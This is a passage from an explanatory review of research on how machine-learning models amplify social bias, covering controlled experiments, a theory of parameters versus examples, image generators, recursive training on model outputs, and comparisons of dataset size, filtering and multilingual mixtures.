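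The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the network classified pictures as inverted or not and the kind of object became the group. This time the network reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. In another experiment, they laid a picture that indicated the group over one that indicated the class and varied how visible each was. The network reduced the bias when the group was hard to recognise and amplified it when the group picture was much clearer than the class picture.

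The researchers changed which feature was easier to recognise, so these experiments are good evidence that ease of recognition affects how much a model exaggerates bias. They suggest that a model is most likely to exaggerate a stereotype when someone's gender or skin colour is obvious and the trait it has to judge is subtle. Adding examples in which group and trait don't go together would make the group a less useful clue, but adding examples with the same skew would not.

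### Networks that are too small or too large

A network with little capacity has to rely on features that are easy to extract. Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers, the width of each layer and the strength of regularisation, which penalises large parameter values. In all three cases, bias amplification was high in the most limited networks, fell as capacity grew, then rose again.

The researchers suggest that a large network can learn to recognise both the object and the inversion, then use the inversion to become more confident in its answers. They did not test this explanation directly. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that larger models should amplify bias less. The V-shape complicates this prediction because, with a fixed training set, larger models amplified bias less only up to a certain size.

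Bias amplification was lowest when regularisation was nearly three times as strong as the level that gave the highest accuracy. A developer who tunes a model for accuracy alone could therefore end up with more amplification than necessary.

### What happened as the training set grew

Hall and colleagues also trained a 110-layer network on subsets containing between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures. They kept the mix of pictures the same in each subset and used the same number of training updates each time, so that networks trained on smaller subsets didn't get less training.

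Accuracy rose steadily as the network trained on more pictures. Bias amplification, however, was low with the smallest subsets, rose with somewhat larger ones, and fell again as the subsets approached the full training set.

The researchers think that networks trained on very few pictures memorise accidental details and never properly learn the link between inversion and class, so they can't exaggerate it. With more pictures, networks learn the link but still recognise the objects poorly, so they rely on the link too much. With even more pictures, they recognise the objects better and need the link less.

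The networks trained on the smallest subsets showed low amplification, but they were also the least accurate, so this result is not a reason to prefer little data. Every subset came from the same collection and had the same skew, so the experiment increased the size of the data but not its breadth. Adding pictures made the networks exaggerate the skew less, but it couldn't remove the skew itself.

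### A theory of parameters and examples

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out mathematically how amplification depends on the number of parameters and examples. Their theory is about performance disparities, and it compares one model trained on two groups together with two models trained on one group each:

ADD = | R₂(joint) − R₁(joint) | / | R₂(separate) − R₁(separate) |

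R₁ and R₂ are the average squared errors for the two groups, and ADD stands for "amplification of difficulty disparity". An ADD above 1 means that training on both groups together widened the gap in error. The same idea applies to other error rates. Suppose separate speech recognisers mistranscribe 5% of words from Londoners and 8% from Glaswegians, while a joint recogniser mistranscribes 3% and 9%. The joint recogniser is better on average if both groups speak equally often, but its gap is twice as wide, so ADD is 2.

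The theory covers a simplified network that randomly mixes the input's features into a fixed number of new quantities, then learns one weight for each. The model's parameter count is the number of these weights. As in the ridge regression described earlier, a penalty discourages extreme weights.

Suppose the inputs have 5,000 features, the model has 1,000 parameters and the penalty is very small. Half the examples come from each group. The table shows what the theory predicts as examples are added:

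| Examples in total | Parameters per example, joint model | Parameters per example, each separate model | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | Above 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | Below 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | About 1 |

With one parameter per example, a model has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including random errors. This often requires extreme weights, which give poor predictions for new cases. The damage differs between groups, so the gap widens. The joint model reaches this point at 1,000 examples, and the separate models reach it at 2,000 because each gets only half the data. The low ADD in that row is largely due to the separate models' poor performance, so it doesn't show that the joint model treats the groups well.

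The groups in this set-up are the same size, and neither has a misleading clue like inversion. They can differ in how much their features vary, how noisy their labels are, and the rule that links features to answers. These differences are enough for a joint model to widen the gap, so balancing the number of examples doesn't guarantee balanced errors.

Regularisation and training time also affect how much a model exaggerates bias. Subramonian and colleagues treated a weaker regularisation penalty as equivalent to longer training, a reasonable approximation for this type of model. With a strong penalty or short training, ADD stayed near 1. As the penalty weakened, ADD generally rose above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and fell below 1 in models with fewer. When a model had about as many parameters as examples, ADD first fell and then rose, so stopping training at the right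 time could keep it lower.

Training on both groups together can also narrow the gap. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. An image network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, but one trained on both colours did about equally well on each. The digits' shapes didn't depend on colour, so what the network learned from the more accurately labelled red digits also applied to green ones. Broader training data could help speakers of a poorly recorded dialect in the same way, as long as the dialect shares enough with better recorded ones.

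### Adding data, with and without a larger model

Both the theory and the CIFAR-100 experiment suggest that, for a fixed model, adding data can increase amplification at first but eventually reduces it. Their agreement is only suggestive, because one concerns gaps in error and the other a link between group and answer.

Developers usually make models larger as they collect more data. If both double, a model that had twice as many parameters as examples still does, so it gets no benefit from a falling ratio. In the theory, its errors may fall for every group, but training on the groups together can still widen the gap between them. In another version of the theory, where a minority group had features that the majority lacked, some of the gap remained however large the model became.

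Broader data can affect amplification differently from more data of the same kind. The theory predicts especially strong amplification when a model has more parameters than examples and the number of features is close to the number of examples. Adding similar examples would move a model out of this range, but a new language or type of image might add many new features along with its examples, so the number of examples per feature might hardly change.

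Large language models usually have far fewer parameters than training tokens. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, for instance, trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. That ratio would put it far from the theory's danger point if every token counted as an independent example, but neighbouring tokens aren't independent, and a rare dialect may supply only a tiny share of them. The theory's simplified network also leaves out much of what real ones do, so the theory is more useful for explaining why amplification can rise and fall than for predicting it in a particular chatbot.

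### Captions that mention the exception

Image generators seem to be a clear case of amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with pictures from LAION, its training data. For each occupation, they calculated

amplification = | G − 50 | − | T − 50 |

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt and occupation. Average amplification was 12.57 percentage points.

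However, the prompts never mentioned the person's gender, while about 60% of the captions did. People were more likely to mention it when it was unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

In the paper's example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. This apparently strong amplification comes from a difference in captions. Women appear in 40% of the training pictures whose captions mention gender, but in only 10% of the others. A prompt that just says "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the model generates women at the same 10% rate found in those pictures.

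Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | Short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Short prompts | 6.76 |
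| Most similar, without gender words | Short prompts | 4.35 |
| Random captions that name the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Only those without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look more faithful than it is, because some captions state the gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model only has to follow the instruction. It drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Captions without gender words are a fairer test, and for those the excess was 2.05 points, much less than 12.57 but still above zero. The excess that remained after both corrections also varied with the wording of the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of".

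The objection convincingly explains what the model learned, but it matters less to users. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets pictures in which 10% of the engineers are women, although the figure in the training data is 25%. The finding suggests fixing this by rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. Adding more pictures captioned in the same way would leave the mismatch between captions and prompts in place.

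### The same model with different settings

Some of the remaining excess may come from how software generates the pictures. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a setting called guidance strengthens the influence of the prompt:

guided change = (1 + w) × change for the prompt − w × change without a prompt

At w = 0, the software uses the model's prediction for the prompt unaltered. A higher w exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from pictures in general. If the model has learned that men are more common among lawyers than among people in general, a higher w exaggerates that difference too.

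Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested models trained on datasets with a known skew, such as handwritten digits that usually appeared on a matching background colour. The same trained models generated pictures that were less skewed than the data when guidance was low and more skewed when it was high.

When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, the share of men also varied with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%. As the number of steps increased, picture quality stopped improving before the share of men stopped rising. The researchers did not measure the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this result shows that bias depends on the settings, but not whether the model exaggerated the bias in its data.

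A developer therefore can't set the gender ratio in the output just by choosing the ratio in the data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how training works, points out that no current training method reliably produces a chosen ratio. It adds that researchers lack studies that trace a numerical skew through every stage from data to finished model.

### Training models on model outputs

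If a model exaggerates a bias and the next model learns from its outputs, the bias could keep growing. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this is already happening, and that biases "compound across generations". Experiments with repeated training have had more mixed results.

If each model copied its predecessor exactly, a skew would stay the same on average, but small distortions can add up. Suppose each model perfectly learns how often its predecessor wrote "she" and "he", then writes new text at a temperature of 0.9. A 70:30 split becomes about 81:19 after five rounds.

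In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on its own output. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new versions by continuing the first 30 tokens of each biography at a temperature of 0.9. The researchers trained the model on these versions, had it write another set, and repeated the process for five rounds.

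The researchers measured bias by having the model read human-written biographies and choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. They combined the differences in accuracy between men's and women's biographies into a single gap score, which rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds, peaking at 20.4 in the fourth. The model became less accurate for male nurses relative to female nurses, and for female professors relative to male professors.

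Meanwhile, the model got better at predicting its training text, possibly because the text in each round was its own writing and had become easier to predict. A developer watching only that measure might have missed the problem. Scores on a test of general knowledge did reveal damage, falling from 42% to 32%, but the decline was slight in the first round, when the gap had already risen to 15.8.

The result was less consistent under other conditions. When the model wrote biographies from scratch after reading three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round, then returned to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge. On the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, the score fluctuated under the original procedure and ended slightly lower than it started.

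The researchers also tried starting each round from a fresh copy of the model, so that only the text carried over. The gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first round but had reached only 17.9 by the fifth. Learning from model-written text seems to have increased the bias once rather than steadily.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found even less growth. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, hostility to humanity or excessive agreeableness, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When they trained fresh copies on documents, a trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. Traits usually stayed the same or faded, and models whose traits grew stronger tended to become less coherent.

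Traits grew more reliably when Roe and colleagues used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. In each round, they trained the same model further to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. This pushes the model further from the original, whereas plain copying gives it a fixed target. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each round.

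Roe and colleagues implanted unusual personality traits, while the biography experiment measured links between gender and profession that were already present in both the model and the human text. A widespread stereotype may survive copying better than an artificial trait, but neither paper tested this. Both papers suggest that repeatedly updating the same model is riskier than training a new one on model-written text.

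Real training data also mix human and model-written text. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human text in the mix prevented or reduced "model collapse", the loss of rare content through repeated training. The main experiments in both papers used only model-written text in later rounds, so they don't show how much human text would be needed to keep a social bias from growing.

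## What happened when image and text datasets were made larger?

Several teams have compared models trained on image collections of very different sizes, the largest with 100 billion captioned pictures. Some report that bigger collections made models fairer, and others that they made models more prejudiced. Part of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different kinds of bias. Most of the bigger collections also differed from the smaller ones in more than size:

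| Smaller collection | Larger collection | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures | 1 billion pictures from Instagram | The source, the subject matter and, in some tests, the training method |
| LAION-400M, 400 million captioned pictures | LAION-2B, 2.3 billion | The strictness of the filter and apparently the length of training |
| Random 1% and 10% samples of WebLI-100B | All 100 billion captioned pictures | How often training repeated each picture |

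### A billion pictures from Instagram

Some of the most encouraging results come from Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They trained image networks on a billion public Instagram pictures from 192 countries, chosen at random from outside the European Union. The networks learned without labels, by matching different crops of the same picture. The researchers compared them with networks trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects.

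In one test, a network received a picture of someone's face and searched 24,108 other portraits for the most similar one. The answer was correct if both people had the same gender label. The networks in this table all learned without labels:

| Training pictures | Network | Correct for darker-skinned women | Correct for lighter-skinned men | Gap between all men and all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
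| ImageNet | Smaller | 50.3% | 92.5% | 31 points |
| Instagram | Smaller | 78.2% | 94.9% | 9 points |
| Instagram | Larger (10 billion parameters) | 90.3% | 95.4% | 2 points |

Switching the smaller network from ImageNet to Instagram cut the performance gap by 22 points. But the Instagram collection was nearly 800 times as large, covered more of the world and contained far more pictures of people. A network that has seen many faces should be better at comparing them. Training the same network on only 1.3 million Instagram pictures, to match ImageNet, would have shown how much of the improvement came from size.

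Goyal and colleagues also counted how often networks gave people's faces non-human labels such as "ape" or "swine". A network trained on ImageNet's human-made labels did so for 1.8 to 6.0% of pictures, depending on the person's gender and skin tone. The largest Instagram network did so for at most 0.2%. The broader data probably didn't cause this difference, though, because a network trained on ImageNet without labels also did so for at most 0.3%.

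The Instagram pictures were also skewed, showing women more often than men. The largest network applied the labels "face" or "people" to 93% of pictures of darker-skinned women but only 57% of those of darker-skinned men. The figures for the network trained on ImageNet without labels were 59% and 32%, a narrower gap. Men more often received labels such as "beard", which also suggest a person, so the network didn't necessarily fail to recognise them as human.

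The last comparison used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes at different incomes. An answer counted as correct if the right object was among the network's five best guesses. Accuracy for low-income homes rose from 48.3% with labelled ImageNet pictures to 59.7% with Instagram pictures and the larger network. For high-income homes it rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that the relative increase in accuracy was 24% for low-income homes and only 11% for high-income homes.

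The same figures look less impressive when expressed as errors, which fell by 22% for low-income homes and 39% for high-income ones. The gap between the two groups shrank only from 29.6 to 26.9 percentage points. So the Instagram networks were better for both groups, but whether they performed more equally across them depends on the measure.

Berg and colleagues (2022), as described by Ghate and colleagues, also found early evidence that larger datasets might reduce bias. They compared gender bias in nine CLIP-style models and found that those with larger training sets tended to be less biased. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size. Ghate and colleagues later found no such trend among 131 models.

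### More hateful captions

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B. The share of captions flagged as hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone rose from 0.298% in the smaller dataset to 0.344% in the larger one.

The researchers report a 12% increase, which is deliberately cautious because they compared the top of one confidence interval with the bottom of the other. Comparing the two estimates directly gives 15%. The detector makes mistakes. For example, it flagged a caption that pleaded for someone to tell a man to burn his trousers. But such mistakes should affect both collections about equally, so they probably don't explain the rise.

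A looser filter might explain it. LAION's makers used an existing CLIP model to discard images that didn't match their captions, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 for LAION-400M but only 0.28 for LAION-2B. Birhane and colleagues also suspect that the larger dataset drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. Under either explanation, the datasets differed in content as well as size.

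### Faces labelled "criminal"

The researchers then tested trained CLIP-style models on the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. They used only photographs with neutral expressions. For each face, a model chose among eight descriptions: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often models of one design, with 428 million parameters, gave a label the highest probability. The last row gives their accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet.

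| | OpenAI's own 400 million pairs | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human being", all faces | 13.4% | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| "Criminal", Black women | 22.1% | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| "Criminal", Black men | 20.4% | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 75.3% | 73.9% | 75.4% |

When trained on LAION-2B, the model scored slightly higher on ImageNet, a test of object recognition, but labelled Black men "criminal" more than five times as often. A developer who checked only the ImageNet score would have missed the increase in mislabelling.

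The size of the jump partly reflects how the test works. A model gives each description a cosine similarity to the picture, and software turns the eight similarities into probabilities:

probability of a label = exp(100 × its cosine) / sum of exp(100 × cosine) over all eight labels

The factor of 100 acts like a very low sampling temperature, so if there were only two labels, with cosines of 0.21 and 0.23, their probabilities would be 12% and 88%. Counting only the top label also hides small differences, and because the photographs are so uniform, a slight shift in the model could change the top label for most of a group at once. In addition, seven of the eight options are insults. The test therefore shows that the larger dataset moved Black men's faces closer to "criminal" relative to the other options, but not how often the model would choose that word if more of the options were neutral.

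Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended the test to 14 models and found that the direction of the effect depended on model size. With the larger dataset, the probability of the "criminal" label rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in large models, but fell by 20% and 47% respectively in small ones. These figures are probably percentage points, because the earlier audit found a similar rise of 63 points, from 14.0% to 77.4%.

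Developers had trained only three of the designs among the 14 models on both datasets, and only one of those is large, so the claim that large models get worse rests on a single design. The two papers' results for the label "human being" also conflict. The 2023 audit found that the large model used the label half as often when trained on the larger dataset, while the 2024 paper reports that the label became more common for every race and gender.

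Both teams used existing models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, instead of training their own for the comparison. The names of the model files suggest that training length also differed. The large model trained on LAION-400M appears to have gone through its dataset 32 times, or about 13 billion image-text pairs, while its LAION-2B counterpart was trained on 32 billion. So the dataset, its filter and the amount of training all changed at once.

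Larger datasets may also teach models prejudices that smaller ones are too sparse to reveal. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the human habit of judging strangers' characters from their faces. They found that the larger a CLIP-style model's training dataset was, the more closely the structure of these biases in the model resembled that in people.

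### Did gender bias double?

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) studied the same move from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, as well as OpenAI's CLIP models. According to Girrbach and colleagues' summary, moving to the larger LAION dataset doubled gender skew and significantly increased race skew.

*Balancing the Picture* (2023) found little difference in gender bias between models trained on the same two datasets. It removed gender words from captions, had models retrieve matching photographs, and measured how far the results favoured one gender. On ordinary photographs, the score was 0.26 for a model trained on LAION-400M and 0.27 for one trained on LAION-2B. On photographs edited to break the link between gender and background, the scores were 0.24 and 0.23. The doubling therefore doesn't hold for every measure of gender bias.

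Al Sahili and colleagues also compared models of equal size trained on different datasets of equal size. OpenAI trained its models on 400 million captioned pictures that it has not released, and OpenCLIP trained its models on LAION-400M. The LAION models showed more gender bias and the OpenAI models showed more racial bias, so neither dataset was better overall. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than the size of the dataset or the model.

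### The same mixture at three sizes

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, came much closer to changing only the dataset's size. They collected 100 billion captioned images from the web, a set they call WebLI-100B. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion images, so each sample had almost the same mix of languages, countries and subjects as the full set.

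The researchers trained CLIP-style models of three sizes on each set, the largest with about 600 million parameters. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, going through the full set once, the middle set ten times or the smallest set a hundred times. Any difference between models of the same size should therefore come from the number of distinct pictures, not from extra training.

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made no significant difference on standard benchmarks, which mostly show Western subjects. The largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. But with ten labelled examples per country, models trained on more data were clearly better at identifying which country a household photograph came from. On photographs from the Dollar Street dataset, the medium model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and the large model's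 rose from 40.9% to 46.3%.

Some rare languages benefited too. Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in India, appeared on only 0.036% of the pages. In a test of matching 3,600 pictures to their captions, the largest model found the right Telugu caption 3.6% of the time after training on 1 billion pairs, 27% after 10 billion and 35% after 100 billion. Maori appeared on 0.001% of pages. That is still about a million pairs in the full set, but the models found the right Maori caption only about 1% of the time at every size.

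Larger datasets hardly changed association biases. Wang and colleagues had models label random ImageNet pictures, most of which are not portraits, as either "male" or "female". An unbiased model would choose each label half the time. The models chose "male" for about 85% of pictures, whatever the size of the training set.

The researchers also showed the models portraits and had them choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". The models linked occupations with gender about as strongly after training on 100 billion image-text pairs as after 10 billion.

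### Why errors and associations respond differently

As with dialects in web text, a model's ability to recognise something rare depends on how many examples it sees, while the associations it learns depend mostly on proportions in the data. Suppose one picture in 10 million shows a particular village festival. A random sample of a billion pictures would contain about 100 of them, and the full 100 billion about 10,000, so a model trained on the full set has a much better chance of learning what the festival looks like.

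Suppose one caption in 10,000 mentions a nurse, and women appear in 70% of the matching pictures. The billion-pair sample already has about 100,000 pictures of nurses, enough to estimate the 70% to within about 0.3 percentage points. The full set has 10 million, but women still appear in 70% of them, so the link between nurses and women stays about as strong.

Girrbach and colleagues found that gender skews in LAION-400M matched those in models, and OLMo 2's stereotype score levelled off early. Both findings fit this explanation.

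The explanation also helps reconcile Wang and colleagues' results with those from LAION. Random samples from one collection keep its proportions, so associations should stay about the same. LAION-2B used a looser rule for including pictures, which could change the proportions and therefore the associations. Wang and colleagues tested associations with gender, not crime, so their experiment can't show whether the "criminal" labels would also have stayed constant in a fixed mixture.

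### Did the gap between groups shrink?

Wang and colleagues state that scaling to 100 billion pairs "improves performance disparity". They measured the largest difference in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street, and between six world regions on GeoDE, another collection of photographs of everyday objects. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, along with the preference for "male":

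| Measure | Model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picture labelled "male" | Small | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| | Medium | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| | Large | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Gap between regions | Small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| | Medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| | Large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Gap between incomes | Small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| | Medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
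| | Large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

The regional gap supports the claim, since it was smallest with 100 billion pairs for all three models. Increasing the dataset from 1 to 100 billion pairs raised the large model's accuracy from 91.5% to 93.6% for African photographs and from 95.2% to 96.3% for European ones. But the small model's accuracy fell for both regions, and its gap narrowed only because accuracy fell slightly more for Europe.

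More data didn't consistently narrow the income gap, which shrank in the small model, grew a little in the medium one and stayed about the same in the large one. Even after training on 100 billion pairs, the large model recognised only 34% of objects from the poorest homes, compared with 66% from the richest. One possible reason is that people seldom post captioned pictures of very poor homes, so even a hundredfold increase in data may add too few of them. The test also sorts household objects into ImageNet categories, which may fit richer homes better.

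A third comparison, between languages, supports a modest version of the claim. After training on 1 billion image-text pairs, the large model's average error in matching captions and pictures was 33 points higher for seven rare languages than for common ones. After 100 billion pairs, the gap was 29 points. The small model's gap was about 28 points in both cases. Larger models seem better able to use the extra examples.

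When the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, the medium model became nearly six points better at identifying the country where a household photograph was taken, but its income gap didn't shrink. A model can therefore learn to tell which country a kitchen is in without becoming equally good at recognising objects in rich and poor homes.

### What predicted bias across 131 models?

Ghate and colleagues compared far more datasets than any of these teams. They ran 26 embedding association tests on 131 CLIP-style models trained on 26 datasets, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. The tests measured how closely models linked groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. A regression then estimated how much each feature of a model contributed to the effect size, d:

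d = baseline + a × log(parameters) + effect of design + effect of dataset + b × log(dataset size)

The equation also lets the baseline and the effects of size vary between types of test. Neither the number of parameters nor the size of the dataset had a significant effect, but the choice of dataset did. Compared with models trained on CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs, effect sizes were 0.33 higher for the LAION family, 0.35 higher for OpenAI's own data and 0.61 higher for DFN, which a neural network had filtered to improve performance.

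CC12M's makers replaced people's names in captions with a generic word for "person". Ghate and colleagues suggest this might explain its low scores, because it removed some clues about social groups. But CC12M was also the smallest dataset, and the only other family with similar scores, YFCC15M, was small too. Most of the large web collections scored between 0.31 and 0.40 above CC12M. Models trained on small datasets may show weaker associations because they have learned less, and the regression can't easily separate this effect from the effect of how the data were chosen.

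The measure also mixes prejudice with harmless knowledge. Eight of the 26 tests concerned flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons, so a model that links pleasant images more strongly with flowers than with insects gets a higher average "bias" score. On these eight tests, larger effect sizes correlated with better performance in every combination of text and images, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.82. For race, age and gender, the correlations were mostly weak, and some of those for gender were negative.

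Filtering for performance could therefore have raised the overall score partly by helping models learn harmless associations. The link between such filters and more bias is still a useful warning, but it doesn't show that DFN made models 0.61 more prejudiced about people. The regression is stronger evidence against a simple rule that more data means less bias, because 29 of the 131 models were trained on LAION subsets of different sizes.

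### What filters remove

Wang and colleagues tested filters directly. They used OpenAI's CLIP model to select 5 billion English pairs from their collection, and built a second filter from a model trained on the raw data to recognise captions that fit their pictures. For comparison, they took a random sample of 5 billion English pairs. The table shows the results for medium models that had each processed 30 billion pairs:

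| | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Dollar Street photographs placed in the right country | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Error on African objects | 7.9% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Random picture labelled "male" | 81.0% | 64.1% | 85.5% |

Both filters made models much worse at identifying where household photographs were taken, probably because such filters keep the pictures that an existing model can match with their captions. If that model is bad at matching pictures of homes in Malawi, the filter will tend to discard good pictures of them along with bad ones. Filtering can therefore make a dataset narrower even when billions of examples remain.

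However, the preference for "male" was lower with the CLIP filter and higher with the second filter at all five points in training where Wang and colleagues measured it. Filters for web text also had mixed effects on stereotype scores.

Filters can also reduce the representation of some demographic groups. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hong and colleagues (2024), which found that CLIP filtering did this in DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers compete to choose the best training pictures from a common pool.

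*DataComp* (2023) reports uneven errors in models trained on filtered pictures. On one set of portraits, the models misclassified Black men as women in 20.7% of cases, East Asian men in 19.3% and Southeast Asian men in 17%. These errors can't all be blamed on the filter, because the faces in the training pictures were also blurred.

Removing duplicates, another common form of filtering, can change what a model associates with what. A second copy of a picture adds no new perspective, but it does affect the proportions of the dataset. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit that found duplicates among nearly 30% of LAION-2B. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) compared models trained on LAION-400M with and without its near-duplicates and found that removing them strengthened some biases and weakened others. A modified procedure that took fairness into account gave better results in nearly all the cases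 studied.

### Giving rare languages a larger share

In their last experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the mix of languages instead of the amount of data. They raised seven rare languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, from a combined 0.8% of the training data to 1% each.

For the medium model with 100 billion pairs, the average error in matching pictures and captions fell from 75.0% to 70.1% for rare languages and rose only from 45.4% to 45.8% for common ones. The benefit was largest with the smallest dataset, 1 billion pairs, where the error for rare languages fell from 87.7% to 78.8%.

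For some languages, increasing the language's share of the data helped more than enlarging the dataset. When models trained on the original mixture of 1 billion image-text pairs had to find the Swahili caption for a picture, their error was 90%. Training on 100 billion pairs reduced it to 79%, but increasing Swahili's share of the 1 billion pairs reduced it to 75%. Averaged over all seven languages, though, using 100 billion pairs helped more than rebalancing the 1 billion.

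Rebalancing also weakened the preference for "male" by about three percentage points at each dataset size. With 100 billion pairs, it fell from 85.5% to 82.7%. The researchers had not tried to change the proportion of men and women in the pictures, so the drop may come from differences in what speakers of different languages photograph or how they write captions. But the gap in recognising objects from different regions grew from 2.8 to 3.5 points, because errors rose more for African photographs than for European ones.

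## Does training on many languages reduce stereotypes?

Adding languages is a good way to test the optimistic argument for broad data. German and Spanish web pages mostly have different authors, who may have grown up with different stereotypes, whereas the mixtures of English corpora described earlier drew on similar pages. Researchers can also keep the total amount of text fixed and change only the number of languages.

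The effect should depend on whether the languages share a stereotype and whether the model pools what it learns from them. Suppose 70% of German sentences about cyclists' manners describe cyclists as rude, compared with 50% of Italian ones. A model that pools equal amounts of both will end up at 60% in each language, so the stereotype weakens in German but strengthens in Italian. If both languages start at 70%, pooling changes nothing. A model that keeps the languages separate will stay at 70% in German and 50% in Italian.

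Holding the total fixed has a cost, because a model that learns five languages sees only a fifth as much text in each.

### Five models with one language and one with five

In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained six language models from scratch. They trained five on a single language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish), using 52 billion tokens of mostly web text per model. They trained the sixth on 20% of each single-language corpus, which gave it a similar total. All six models had the same design. The single-language models had 2.6 billion parameters, and the multilingual model had 2.8 billion because it needed a larger vocabulary.

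The researchers tested the models on CrowS-Pairs and on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. A story might mention a girl and a boy, and the question might ask who is bad at maths. The story makes the answer clear in half the cases and gives no clue in the rest, where the right answer is "unknown".

Both tests are in English, so the researchers translated them with DeepL, a commercial translation service. Fluent speakers checked samples of 58 CrowS-Pairs sentences. On average, they judged 50 translations correct and 48 as biased as the original.

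In all five languages, the multilingual model scored closer to 50% on CrowS-Pairs than the matching single-language model did. It also answered more BBQ questions correctly in every language. Nie and colleagues conclude that multilingual training "effectively mitigates bias".

### Less prejudice or less knowledge?

The multilingual model improved on BBQ because it chose "unknown" much more often when the story didn't reveal the answer. On stories that revealed the answer, it scored slightly worse than the single-language models. A model that always chose "unknown" would get half of BBQ right without understanding any of it, while random guessing would get a third right.

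BBQ's bias score for stories without a clue is also sensitive to this caution:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

Here b is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person. If b is 60%, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 0.16, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.08. The second score is half the first, even though both models give the same share of stereotyped answers when they name someone. Users still benefit if a model stops guessing about people, but it may do so because it is more cautious in general, not because its stereotypes are weaker.

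The multilingual model also did worse at reading comprehension in each language. On Belebele, a test with four options per question, it got 27 to 30% right, barely better than guessing, while the single-language models got 32 to 35%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the multilingual model had too little text in each language to learn enough general knowledge. It may also have had too little text to learn the stereotypes.

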